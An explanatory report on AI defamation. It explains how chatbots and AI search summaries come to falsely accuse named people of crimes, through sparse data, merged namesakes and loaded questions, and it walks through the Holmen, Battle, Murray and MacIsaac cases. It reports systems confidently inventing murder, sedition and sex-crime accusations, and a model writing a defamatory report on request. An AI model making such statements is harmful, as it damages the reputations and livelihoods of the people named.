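# Who language models defame by mistake: the victims in the documented cases

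## How a chatbot comes to make false statements about a real person

Large language models power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and write the summaries that now appear above many web search results. They sometimes falsely state that a real, named person has committed a crime. In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) recounts how Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, typed his name and location into Copilot, which falsely described him as the culprit in cases he had covered. The two errors probably have different causes. Bernklau's name appears on years of articles about crime, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave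 some questions* reports that the privacy organisation noyb searched newspaper archives for Holmen's name and found no connection to any murder case.

### Predicting the next word

A language model writes by prediction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for the general public, describes how this works. During training the model analyses a huge body of text for the way words appear together in context. When a user asks something, it uses those patterns to predict the most likely next word, then the one after it, and so on to the end of the answer. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which can be whole words or parts of words.)

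When a model has to continue the words "Marit Oskolund is a", where Marit Oskolund is an invented person, it gives every possible next word a probability. "Norwegian" probably gets a high one because the name looks Scandinavian, "librarian" and "lawyer" get lower ones, and unrelated words get almost none. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce a different biography another time. Each word also narrows what can follow. After "was convicted of", a crime has to come next, and then a court, a year and a sentence will fit very well.

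Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The training text does not label statements as true or false, as OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* points out. The same post observes that large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open, though they still get facts wrong, and attributes the difference to the kinds of pattern in the data. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, but a particular stranger's birthday follows none, so a model that has not learned the date can only produce something that looks like one. The research paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) asked three popular models for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

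Companies train their models further after this stage, partly to make them decline when they lack reliable information, and many models now decline when a user asks about an unknown private person. But guessing has been hard to eliminate. OpenAI says models keep learning to guess because the main benchmarks reward lucky guesses.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, gave an early account of how this leads to false accusations. A model mostly generates new sentences that resemble its training data rather than copying from it. This makes the model useful, but also lets it produce claims that no one ever published. When asked about the crimes of Richard Nixon, who appears very often in the training data, a model is likely to answer accurately. If the person appears rarely, it may instead give what the paper calls a "best guess", based on a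 statistical correlation. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that a court had found Lemley himself liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He has written academic articles about trade secrets, and he and his coauthors suggest that this association led to the error. The newer GPT-4 did not repeat it.

An invented crime report reads like a real one because the model has learned the form of such reports along with their contents. News stories about trials give ages, places, charges, sentences and a line about the shock to the community, and a model can make up these details for any name. Henderson and colleagues found that models also make up quotations and attribute them to invented articles in reputable newspapers. A review on the law site Jotwell says fictitious scholarly citations similarly result from a prediction that the cited pieces "ought to" exist. Readers are less likely to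 doubt an accusation with a date, a court and a named newspaper than a vague one, because it looks as if somebody has already checked it. They have even less reason for doubt when chatbots are right about so much else.

Most researchers call such an output a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concedes that it has little in common with human hallucination, and Henderson and colleagues warn that "hallucinate" and "lie" both suggest that the model has a mind. "Confabulation" is a somewhat better term. It also comes from psychology, but it describes an error in what is said rather than in what is perceived. For a language model, it means a fluent false statement produced without any intent to deceive or instruction to lie.

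The last part of that definition excludes much AI-written defamation. *HarmProfile* (2026), a study of harmful model outputs, records a prompt that told the model Qwen3.6-35B to "create a defamatory report" with a false allegation against a famous businessman, and the model wrote one. The falsehood came from the user, whereas Holmen and Bernklau had asked for information. The distinction is less clear when a question presumes guilt, and companies have an interest in blurring it. Responding to one lawsuit, a Google spokesman said that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading.

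### Answers from memory and answers from search

When a chatbot answers from memory, the model draws only on what it absorbed in training and looks up no documents. The program joins the company's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new question into one long text, which the model continues. The model may make a false statement about Marit Oskolund because its training data contains one, or because the data contains so little about her that the model completes her biography with whatever usually follows such a name. The data may also contain a lot about a different Oskolund, or a lot of text in which her name appears near other people's deeds. Earlier turns can also steer the answer, since they are part of the text that the model continues. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen had entered his brother's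 name the same day, and that noyb acknowledged his earlier searches could have influenced the false answer about him.

An answer from search takes more steps, and each one adds its own way to go wrong.

1. The system turns the user's question into a search query. If the query is only a name, it does not separate the people who share that name.
2. A search engine returns web pages. Some may concern somebody else, and some may be wrong to begin with.
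3. The system places passages from those pages in front of the model. A passage cut from a long article can lose the sentence that explains who did what.
4. The model writes a summary, by the same word-by-word prediction as before. It can join facts from separate pages into one story, or add something that none of the pages contains.
5. The system attaches links to parts of the summary. A link can lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it, and few readers will click to find out.

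A German court described several of these failures in a case about AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. In January 2026 Overviews falsely tied a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary to scams and subscription traps. The two firms argued that the text had mixed in facts about unrelated companies. In May 2026 LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, granted most of the preliminary injunction they had asked for. The judges compared the Overviews with the linked pages and found that none connected the publishers with the dubious company that the summary associated them with, or accused them of frequently changing names. The source listed first did not mention them. The court concluded that the Overviews contained new statements of Google's own that went beyond anything in the search results. The comparison shows that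 Google was not just passing on what others had written, but not which step failed. The system may have retrieved an irrelevant page or carelessly merged two firms in the summary, and either error would produce much the same text.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a similar complaint. AI-written text at the top of Google's results stated that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although the government had never sued it. According to a New York Times report, carried by The Star as *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, the company's chief executive found Reddit posts that cited the false Google results. An AI system that answers from search results can later retrieve those posts.

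Search can also remove an error. ChatGPT now searches the web when a user asks who someone is, and since that change it has stopped producing the false murder story about Holmen, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). One would expect this if the model had made up the story because it lacked information about him, since search gives it true information to summarise, or at least pages that don't accuse him of murder. It is much less clear that search protects a person whose name brings up pages full of real crimes. The theoretical analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also applies to models with search.

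### Three kinds of question

What the user typed matters as much as what the system looked up. A person question asks neutrally about a named person, as in "Who is Marit Oskolund?" An accusation question links a named person to wrongdoing, as in "Has Marit Oskolund been accused of fraud?" A list question names the wrongdoing and leaves the model to supply the people, as in "Which Norwegian librarians have been convicted of fraud?" The answer to a list question may include Oskolund even though the user never typed her name and may never have heard of her.

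The type of question affects what the model predicts. After a person question, a crime is only one of many ways the biography could continue. An accusation question already puts the crime in the text that the model continues, and some wordings assume guilt. The Jotwell review gives the example of a query asking of which crimes a certain professor "has been convicted". To answer honestly, the model has to reject the question, because a direct answer would be a list of crimes. Henderson and colleagues warned in 2023 that asking about allegations against any individual could produce a false and convincing narrative. Developers still test for this, and the report on the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes prompts about a lawsuit that never existed. A list question pushes the model to supply more names, because a short list looks like a poor answer.

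A user can ask an accusation question without suspecting anyone. In the Munich case, the search consisted of the publisher's name and *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. LG München I noted that Google's autocomplete had offered that word to people who typed the name, so a customer who only wanted the publisher's website could have arrived at the accusation question with one click. Both Overviews then opened with "Ja" ("yes"), followed by the false accusation.

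### What counts as defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation and reaches someone other than its subject. In the United States, the person suing must generally also prove that the publisher was at fault. A private individual usually has to show negligence, while a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

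Those requirements make lawsuits a poor measure of how often models produce false accusations, or against whom. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia dismissed the case in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and had quickly found it was untrue. The Star reports that the judge held a statement is not defamatory if its reader does not believe it to be factual. People who discover a falsehood by looking themselves up may be unable to show that anyone else saw it. Holmen instead went to Norway's data protection authority, with a complaint filed for him by noyb (2025). It relies on the European rule that personal data must be accurate, which applies whether or not anyone else read or believed the story.

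In this report, a documented case is a chatbot's false accusation against an identifiable person or firm that appears in a court file, an official complaint or established reporting. It counts even if no lawsuit succeeded, because the question is who gets accused.

### Why wrong, and why an accusation

ChatGPT falsely called Holmen a murderer. His complaint was the second that noyb brought against OpenAI over a confabulation. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong.

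Why a model makes false statements about a person is a separate question from why those statements are accusations rather than a wrong birthday, a wrong employer or a prize the person never won. If a model has almost no text about Marit Oskolund, for example, that explains why it gets her biography wrong, but not why it calls her a fraudster rather than a dentist.

Four explanations are on offer for the documented cases:

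- The training data held little about the person, and the model filled the gap with something plausible.
- The model confused the person with someone else who has the same or a similar name.
- The person's name appeared in published text beside crimes that other people had committed, and the answer moved the crime onto the wrong person.
- The user's question already carried the accusation, and the answer went along with it.

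Scarce text about a person mainly helps explain why a model's answer is wrong, while a loaded question mainly helps explain why the answer is an accusation, though not why the model didn't simply answer no. Confusion with a namesake who committed a crime can explain both, as can a person's name appearing alongside other people's crimes, because in either case the model attributes a real crime to the wrong person.

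More than one of these explanations can apply to the same case, so the cause of a single false statement is hard to identify. The false claim of a trade-secrets judgment against Mark Lemley could have come from the articles that put his name next to the subject. It could equally have come from the question, since Henderson and colleagues introduce the example while discussing what happens when a user asks which crimes a person has committed or been accused of. Separating the two would have required also asking the same model "Who is Mark Lemley?" and asking it the loaded question about a law professor who had never written about trade secrets.

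## People the model has read little about

Solid theory supports the sparse-data explanation, which is that a model invents details about a person when it has read little about them. A mathematical result predicts roughly how often a model will be wrong about rarely mentioned facts, and experiments on the inner workings of models show why they invent answers about some names but respond "I don't know" to others.

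### Facts that appear only once

The mathematical result comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It concerns "arbitrary facts" such as birthdays, which follow no pattern.

By analogy, suppose a birdwatcher notes down 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet in the notebook is about 20%, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Many species seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. If nearly every species had turned up many times, the birdwatcher could be fairly sure of having seen almost all of them.

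The same reasoning applies to birthdays as to birds. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in the training data many times, while somebody else's may appear once, in an obituary. If 20% of the statements of birthdays in the data are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of new questions, drawn from the same mix of people, will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the data. Any date the model gives for such a person will almost certainly be wrong, because 364 of the 365 possible dates are. So the model will get about 20% of the questions wrong.

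In the theory, models make errors on facts that are missing from their training data. A good model can memorise facts that appear there once, and those facts are used only to estimate how common questions about the missing ones will be.

The paper's exact result is a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that contain a fact appearing only once. E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) is trained on 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of which give a birthday that appears only once. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 1.5, so the model will get at least about 18% of questions wrong.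 The paper also proves that a calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20% here, so the minimum is close to the best such a model can do. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, and the formula no longer gives a minimum error rate.

The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The theorem requires a weaker condition of a language model, that the answers to which it assigns a fairly high probability make up about the same share of its output as of real text. The first stage of training pushes models towards this, because a model that doesn't meet the condition could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down. A calibrated model also can't avoid errors by answering "I don't know" every time, because that answer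 is rare in real text. An obituary gives the date of birth or leaves it out, and a model that imitates obituaries will do the same.

The theorem also assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. These assumptions are unrealistic, but the authors expect more realistic ones to produce even more errors.

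The calibration assumption is a bigger problem, because finished chatbots don't meet it. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and less closely afterwards. The paper says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which are the models produced by the first stage of training. One could easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a fixed list of questions and answers and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the coauthor Santosh Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". It shows why a model starts out with a tendency to invent things, but not how much of that tendency remains in a finished chatbot.

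"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. The chatbot gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Chatbots also gave wrong titles for his dissertation, all of them plausible for a machine learning researcher. When a model has a little information about someone, its inventions tend to fit that information.

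*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, suggests that the notes of public meetings are a source of facts that appear only once on the web, because they may record unremarkable details that no other page mentions. Semi-public people get into the training data in much this way, for example as the treasurer of a sailing club or a parent who spoke against a new road. According to the paper, models have no statistical need to invent the titles of academic articles, since few real titles would be missing from the data. But models often invent articles, so rarity can't be the only cause of confabulation.

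### Familiar names and the refusal to answer

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines how a chatbot comes to decline a question about an unfamiliar name. The study used Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google.

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers. Researchers can partly break these lists down into "features", patterns that become active when something specific is present, such as a reference to basketball. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

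Researchers found some features inside language models that are active on familiar names and others that are active on unfamiliar ones. The same features worked for players, films, cities and songs. One is active on names such as LeBron James. Another is active on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features for unfamiliar names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

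A feature could be active on unknown names without affecting the answer, so the team artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, and asked it 100 questions about unknown items. The model declined almost every question, and the same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When the team removed the model's ability to represent the feature, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on refusals overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

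Researchers later traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic. They first had it simply continue a text, without the chatbot format. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with a name unknown to the model, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user put the question to it as a chatbot, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of such a person. The researchers worked out roughly what happens in between:

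1. In any conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default.
2. Any name also tends to activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" ones.
3. If the name is a familiar one, such as Michael Jordan, features tied to that person activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group.
4. With the refusal out of the way, other parts of the model supply the answer, "Basketball".

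The model therefore refuses by default, and a familiar name suppresses the refusal. The researchers could also suppress it by manually strengthening the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The weakness is in the third step, because a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has the fact the user wants. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had no part in writing. When they asked the same about a less prominent researcher, it declined to answer. The "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined there too. So Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then guessed a paper from the right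 field.

The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They had to activate the features much more strongly than normal to get interesting effects, and strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features didn't stop the model from saying which sport Michael Jordan plays. Neither study examined the models behind ChatGPT.

### Why semi-public people should fare worst

A person needs two things to go wrong before a chatbot makes up a biography for them. The model has to answer rather than decline, and it has to lack the facts. Some invented numbers show how these combine:

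| Person asked about | Chance that the model answers | Chance that an answer is false | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 5% | 95% | about 5 |
| Semi-public | 80% | 40% | 32 |
| Famous | 99% | 4% | about 4 |

The model usually declines to answer questions about private people, so they are nearly as safe as famous ones. Semi-public people are at greater risk, because the model recognizes their names well enough to answer but has read too little about them to answer well. An academic with a few articles, or a councillor in a small town, could easily be in this position.

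A base model, by contrast, has no trained habit of declining, so it would make the most errors about the private person, with about 95 false answers per 100 questions. Training a model to decline should therefore move most of the errors from private people to semi-public ones. Researchers can test this prediction by asking models about many people.

There is little direct evidence about semi-public people. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every item that fell between known and unknown, which is probably where most of these people would be. Karpathy is an example from that middle range, but he is fairly famous, and the error was to credit him with a paper he didn't write, not to accuse him of wrongdoing.

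### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen's case seems at first to be an accusation made out of nothing. According to the complaint that noyb sent to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025, he comes from Trondheim and has three sons. He has never held public office, his job doesn't put him in the public eye, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. He asked ChatGPT a neutral question, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?"

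The answer described him as a Norwegian who "gained attention due to a tragic event". It falsely stated that he had murdered two of his sons in Trondheim in December 2020, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, which it correctly identified as Norway's maximum penalty. It also falsely stated that the case had shocked the nation and received wide media coverage.

Some of the details were true, however. The answer gave the right hometown and the right number of sons, and according to the complaint, the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one. The Decoder reports that noyb says ChatGPT shouldn't have had this information.

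Luck could explain more of this than it seems. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a natural guess for any Norwegian. If one in ten invented stories about Norwegian families were set there, and one in twenty had three sons, then one in 200 would get both details right. Those figures are guesses, but ChatGPT has answered questions about an enormous number of people, and at that scale such coincidences must happen regularly. A man also has more reason to complain about a false murder story when the family in it matches his own. If it wasn't luck, either the training data contained a little text about Holmen, or the details came from the conversation itself.

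The biggest gap in the evidence is the rest of the conversation. Holmen had already asked about his brother and had other exchanges in the same chat, but noyb released only a screenshot of the false answer. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory function was off, which would rule out details carried over from other chats but not from earlier in this one. If Holmen had mentioned his sons or his hometown, that would explain the true details. The murder story would also be easier to explain if an earlier answer had included a crime.

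However, noyb says that other accounts could get the same false answer. If so, the earlier turns can't have been essential, because those accounts wouldn't have contained them. This would be the best evidence available that the story came from the model's own training, but noyb hasn't published it. The Decoder tried to get the story from ChatGPT, Mistral, Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and failed with all five. This doesn't prove much, because nobody had claimed that the last four accused Holmen, and The Decoder was probably testing a different version of ChatGPT from the one he used. ChatGPT had gained web search by the time noyb filed its complaint.

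When noyb searched newspaper archives, it found nothing linking Holmen's name to a murder. This makes it less likely that the model confused him with someone of exactly the same name, or that his name appeared in its training data beside a report of someone else's crime. The search isn't conclusive, because newspaper archives are only part of a model's training data and a search for his full name could miss a person with a similar one. Still, a lack of information about Holmen is the best explanation left.

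Holmen's case fits the theory poorly, though, because he was a private person rather than a semi-public one, and a refusal mechanism like Claude's should have protected him. Perhaps the version of ChatGPT he used was worse at declining to answer. Or perhaps the chat about his brother had given the model at least one relative's name, and possibly facts about the family, so Holmen's own name was no longer completely unfamiliar. Only the full chat could show whether this second explanation is right.

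No regulator has settled the case. When Holmen complained to OpenAI, the company sent him a template reply. noyb then asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. noyb also tried to keep the case in Norway, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office was mostly sales staff and had no real power over the model. This seems to have failed, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since become the lead authority. In late November 2026, noyb's page still listed the case as pending, and the latest entry was from June 2025.

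### Murray v. Alphabet

A Utah man named Murray is suing Google's parent company, claiming that AI Overviews falsely reported sex crime allegations against him. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* described the lawsuit in 2026, just after it had moved to a federal court. Murray says the allegations appear nowhere except in the Overview and that Google's system made them up.

Unlike Holmen, Murray says people around him saw the text. He alleges that strangers confronted him in shops and petrol stations, that clients left him, and that he may go bankrupt.

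It is hard to tell whether scarce information explains the Overview. The passages of the complaint that Reason quotes don't describe what had been published about Murray before or mention a namesake. He had clients and contracts, so he may well have had some presence online, which would make him semi-public, but that is an inference from one line about his losses.

Even if everything Murray alleges is true, Google's system may have confused him with a namesake. He claims that no other source makes these accusations about him, but a page could still make them about somebody else, and Murray is a common surname. When few pages match a name, a search engine is likely to return pages about other people. If one of those people had faced a criminal charge, the summary could have attached it to Murray. The lack of pages about him would then be part of the cause, since hundreds of them would have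 displaced the pages about other people, but the charge itself would have come from a page about someone else. The pages that Google's system retrieved would help to show whether this happened.

### Why a crime?

Scarce information about a person explains why a model's answer is wrong better than it explains why the answer describes a crime. Birthdays are a misleading example because any guess at an unknown birthday is almost certainly wrong. A model with no information about Holmen could still have answered correctly that he had never murdered anyone, since that is true of nearly everybody.

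The formula reflects this. A yes-or-no question, such as whether someone has a murder conviction, has only one wrong answer. E is then 1 and the second term is 2, which puts the lower limit on errors below zero, so the theorem doesn't predict any errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has a separate theorem for questions with few possible answers, in which the minimum error depends on how well the best model of a given type can tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that rejected every claim of a murder conviction would do extremely well at that.

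Unlike a yes-or-no question, Holmen's question, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", has a vast number of possible wrong answers, so the theorem is relevant again, at least for a base model. But it predicts only that the biography will be wrong, and most wrong biographies are harmless.

A later paper, *Innovation* (2026), restates the result in terms of "missing mass", roughly the share of real-world statements that the training data didn't include, and finds that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is about equal to it. One version assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. A looser version lets the probabilities differ from the average, but only by a limited factor. Neither allows for differences as large as those between statements about people's lives. A random Norwegian man is far more likely to have a job than to be a murderer, so a model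 that had learned how common each is among Norwegians would hardly ever choose "Holmen is a murderer" over "Holmen has a job".

But a model learns from text about Norwegians, and the people named in that text are a very different sample from the population. Supporters of the sparse-data explanation can therefore reply that unknown people's full names mostly get into the news when something terrible has happened. Suppose that in one year the newspapers of a town of 100,000 people name ten private residents as convicted criminals and forty for other reasons. A random resident then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of those criminals, while a random private resident named in the newspapers has a 1 in 5 chance. For a model trained on those newspapers, an unknown full name would be a fairly strong sign of a crime, even though almost nobody in the town is a criminal.

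The opening of ChatGPT's false answer about Holmen fits this reply well. It gave no profession for him and described him as someone who had attracted attention, as the subjects of "Who is X?" questions usually have. The answer then had to include a reason for the attention, and after the words "tragic event", an accident or a crime was the natural continuation.

The strength of this effect depends on whose names newspapers print. Local papers also name many amateur footballers, choir members and people who have just died. In several European countries, journalists often leave out the names of suspects and even of convicted criminals. Reports of tragedies name victims, witnesses and grieving relatives too, so if the reply is right, models should also produce false stories in which the person is a victim rather than the culprit. Neither noyb nor The Decoder gives any figures on this.

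Researchers could test whether the contents of the news explain accusations like the one against Holmen. They could take a large sample of full names that occur only a few times in web text, and calculate the share that belong to the culprit in a crime. They could then ask a model about thousands of invented names, and calculate the share of the made-up biographies that describe a criminal. If both shares were about 2%, the contents of the news would be enough to explain the accusations. If the share among the biographies were far higher, something else would have to be making models invent crimes.

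Training could correct for this by making models especially cautious about accusations. But benchmarks that reward lucky guesses penalize a false accusation of murder no more than a wrong birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 90% chance of being right. An accusation might deserve a threshold of 99%, where a mistake would lose 99 points. According to the paper, penalties would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but this is impractical because the harm varies so much between uses.

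ChatGPT falsely accused the American law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, although the web contained a lot of text about him. Even a good measurement of rare names wouldn't help with accused people who, like him, aren't obscure.

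## People confused with someone else

In a namesake error, a language model attributes true facts about one person to another with the same or a similar name. If the first person committed a crime, the mix-up explains both why the model made a mistake and why the mistake was an accusation. This can happen even when the victim is well known.

This explanation is also easier to check than the others. If a chatbot has given someone another person's record, the details in its answer should match a real case. noyb searched archives and found no match for Holmen, which is the main reason to doubt that this happened to him. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the clearest documented case of a namesake error, the other man was easy to find.

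### How two people become one

Suppose two fictional women are both called Marit Oskolund. One is a librarian in Bergen who appears on four web pages, including her library's staff list. The other is an accountant in Oslo who has been convicted of fraud and appears on 36 pages, nearly all of them news reports. A festival organiser who wants to book the librarian for a talk types "Marit Oskolund" into a search engine that writes summaries.

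1. The search engine looks for pages that match the two words. The organiser knows which woman she means, but nothing in her query does.
2. It picks ten pages. If it picks them in proportion to what exists, nine concern the accountant and one concerns the librarian.
3. The system cuts passages out of those pages. News reports usually give a full name, an age and a town at the top and then switch to the surname, so a passage from the middle may contain only "Oskolund received three years in prison".
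4. The model gets all the passages together, along with a question about one person, and writes about one person. The librarian of Bergen now has a fraud conviction, which is false.

Every statement in the summary links to a real source. A reader who checks the link beside the conviction will find a newspaper report of someone named Marit Oskolund going to prison.

Assuming that pages with the same name are about the same person is a reasonable rule. Two of the 40 pages drawn at random are about the same woman roughly 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because nine in ten are about the accountant. But the errors fall almost entirely on the librarian. If one page is about her, a second page drawn at random is about the accountant about nine times in ten. A developer who measured only the average would conclude that the rule mostly works.

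The confusion is worse when the namesake was involved in a crime, because a trial can produce dozens of pages about a previously unknown person in a month, while a thirty-year career in a library produces only a handful. People are presumably often confused with better-known footballers too, but they don't sue over being credited with a sporting achievement.

Answers from memory can go wrong in a similar way. Ferrando and colleagues found features in language models that respond to familiar names, and a name can be familiar because of somebody else. When a private person shares a name with a notorious one, a model that would otherwise decline to answer should therefore respond with facts about the notorious person. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, though it follows fairly naturally from how the mechanism works.

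### Measuring merged biographies

FActScore (2023), the usual measure for scoring machine-written biographies, misses these errors. It splits a biography into short claims, checks each against a reference source and reports the share that the source supports. Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee pointed out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) that a paragraph can be false even when every claim in it is supported, because the claims may be true of different people. Their alternative, D-FActScore, gives credit only to claims that are true of the same person.

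A summary might contain four true facts about the librarian Marit Oskolund and two about an accountant with the same name. Checking each fact separately against pages about anyone with that name gives a perfect score, while requiring every fact to fit the librarian gives four out of six. Chiang and Lee had four open models write biographies from retrieved documents, and the stricter score was more than 10% lower. Even the stricter score gives a false conviction the same weight as a false hometown.

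Later work has mostly tested whether models can keep namesakes apart when they have documents about both. *AmbigDocs* (2024), by Yoonsang Lee, Xi Ye and Eunsol Choi, used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things that share a name, to build questions with several correct answers. A good response gives every answer and matches each to the right person or thing. The models tested often merged the namesakes or left it unclear which one they meant. A 2025 study by Han Wang and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, made the task harder by adding irrelevant and false documents. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got the full set of answers exactly right for about a third of the questions.

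These results show that merging was a common failure, but they can't give the rate for a current search product, because the models are old and the third study's score mixes confusion over names with plain misinformation. People who share a name are also easier to tell apart in the Wikipedia material than in real life. Each has an article that opens by saying who they are, while the librarian has only a line in a staff list.

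### *Battle v. Microsoft*

Jeffery Battle is a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor in Maryland, also known as The Aerospace Professor. In 2023, a search for his name on Microsoft's Bing could produce a short summary that introduced him correctly and then falsely stated that he had been sentenced to eighteen years in prison for seditious conspiracy. The man who received that sentence was Jeffrey Battle, whose first name is spelled slightly differently.

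Most documented cases rest on a screenshot from the victim, but in this one an outside witness, the law professor Eugene Volokh, ran the search himself and got the false text. *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, his post on The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the men have nothing in common except their similar names, and that he knew of no other site that connected them. So Bing took the individual facts from the web but made the connection between them itself.

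The words "However, Battle" turned what would have been two badly laid out sentences about two men into a story about a respectable professor with a hidden past. The next sentence, which BCLP's *AI and your business libel risks* quotes from the complaint, begins with "He", so by then a reader had no reason to suspect that a second man was involved.

One would also expect a language model to write "however." Writers use the word when a second fact is surprising given the first, and a professor's conviction for a terrorism offence is very surprising. A person checking the summary might have taken the surprise as a hint that there were two men. A model that has to continue a paragraph about one man can instead join the two facts with a contrast, as many writers do in the text it was trained on.

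The difference in spelling gave limited protection, because search engines deliberately tolerate small differences to help people who misspell a name find the right person. This does little harm in an ordinary list of results, where each link has its own title and extract. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast episode *Large Libel Models*, Volokh suggested that a user who saw such a list instead of the summary might have realised that the stories concerned two different people.

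Battle sued in July 2023, representing himself. He asked for $25 million, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Volokh thought the complaint had flaws but that Battle might have a serious argument. American law generally protects a website from liability for what other people publish. Volokh doubted that this would cover Microsoft, because the libel came from combining information that none of the original pages had combined. Battle also alleged that he had told Microsoft about the error and that the company hadn't promptly fixed it, which could matter a great deal for proving fault.

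No court has decided any of this. Microsoft asked for arbitration under its account terms of service, and the US District Court for the District of Maryland agreed in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003. Microsoft said, and he did not rebut, that he had also accepted updated terms in October 2023, three months after he sued, by clicking a button marked "Next". The terms covered any dispute about Bing or Copilot, so on 23 October 2024 the judge sent the case to a private arbitrator and put the lawsuit on hold. A victim who had never held a Microsoft account would presumably have avoided arbitration.

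Battle's case was the second American lawsuit over AI libel that Volokh knew of. By June 2026 he counted nine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) uses Battle's case as its example of a system merging unrelated documents about people with similar names. The two newest suits make a more traditional complaint, that an AI summary identified the right people but overstated what published documents alleged about them.

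### Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia and a winner of the Juno Awards, Canada's main music prizes. In December 2025 he said he had learned that an AI Overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert there. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly, as 105.9 The Region reports.

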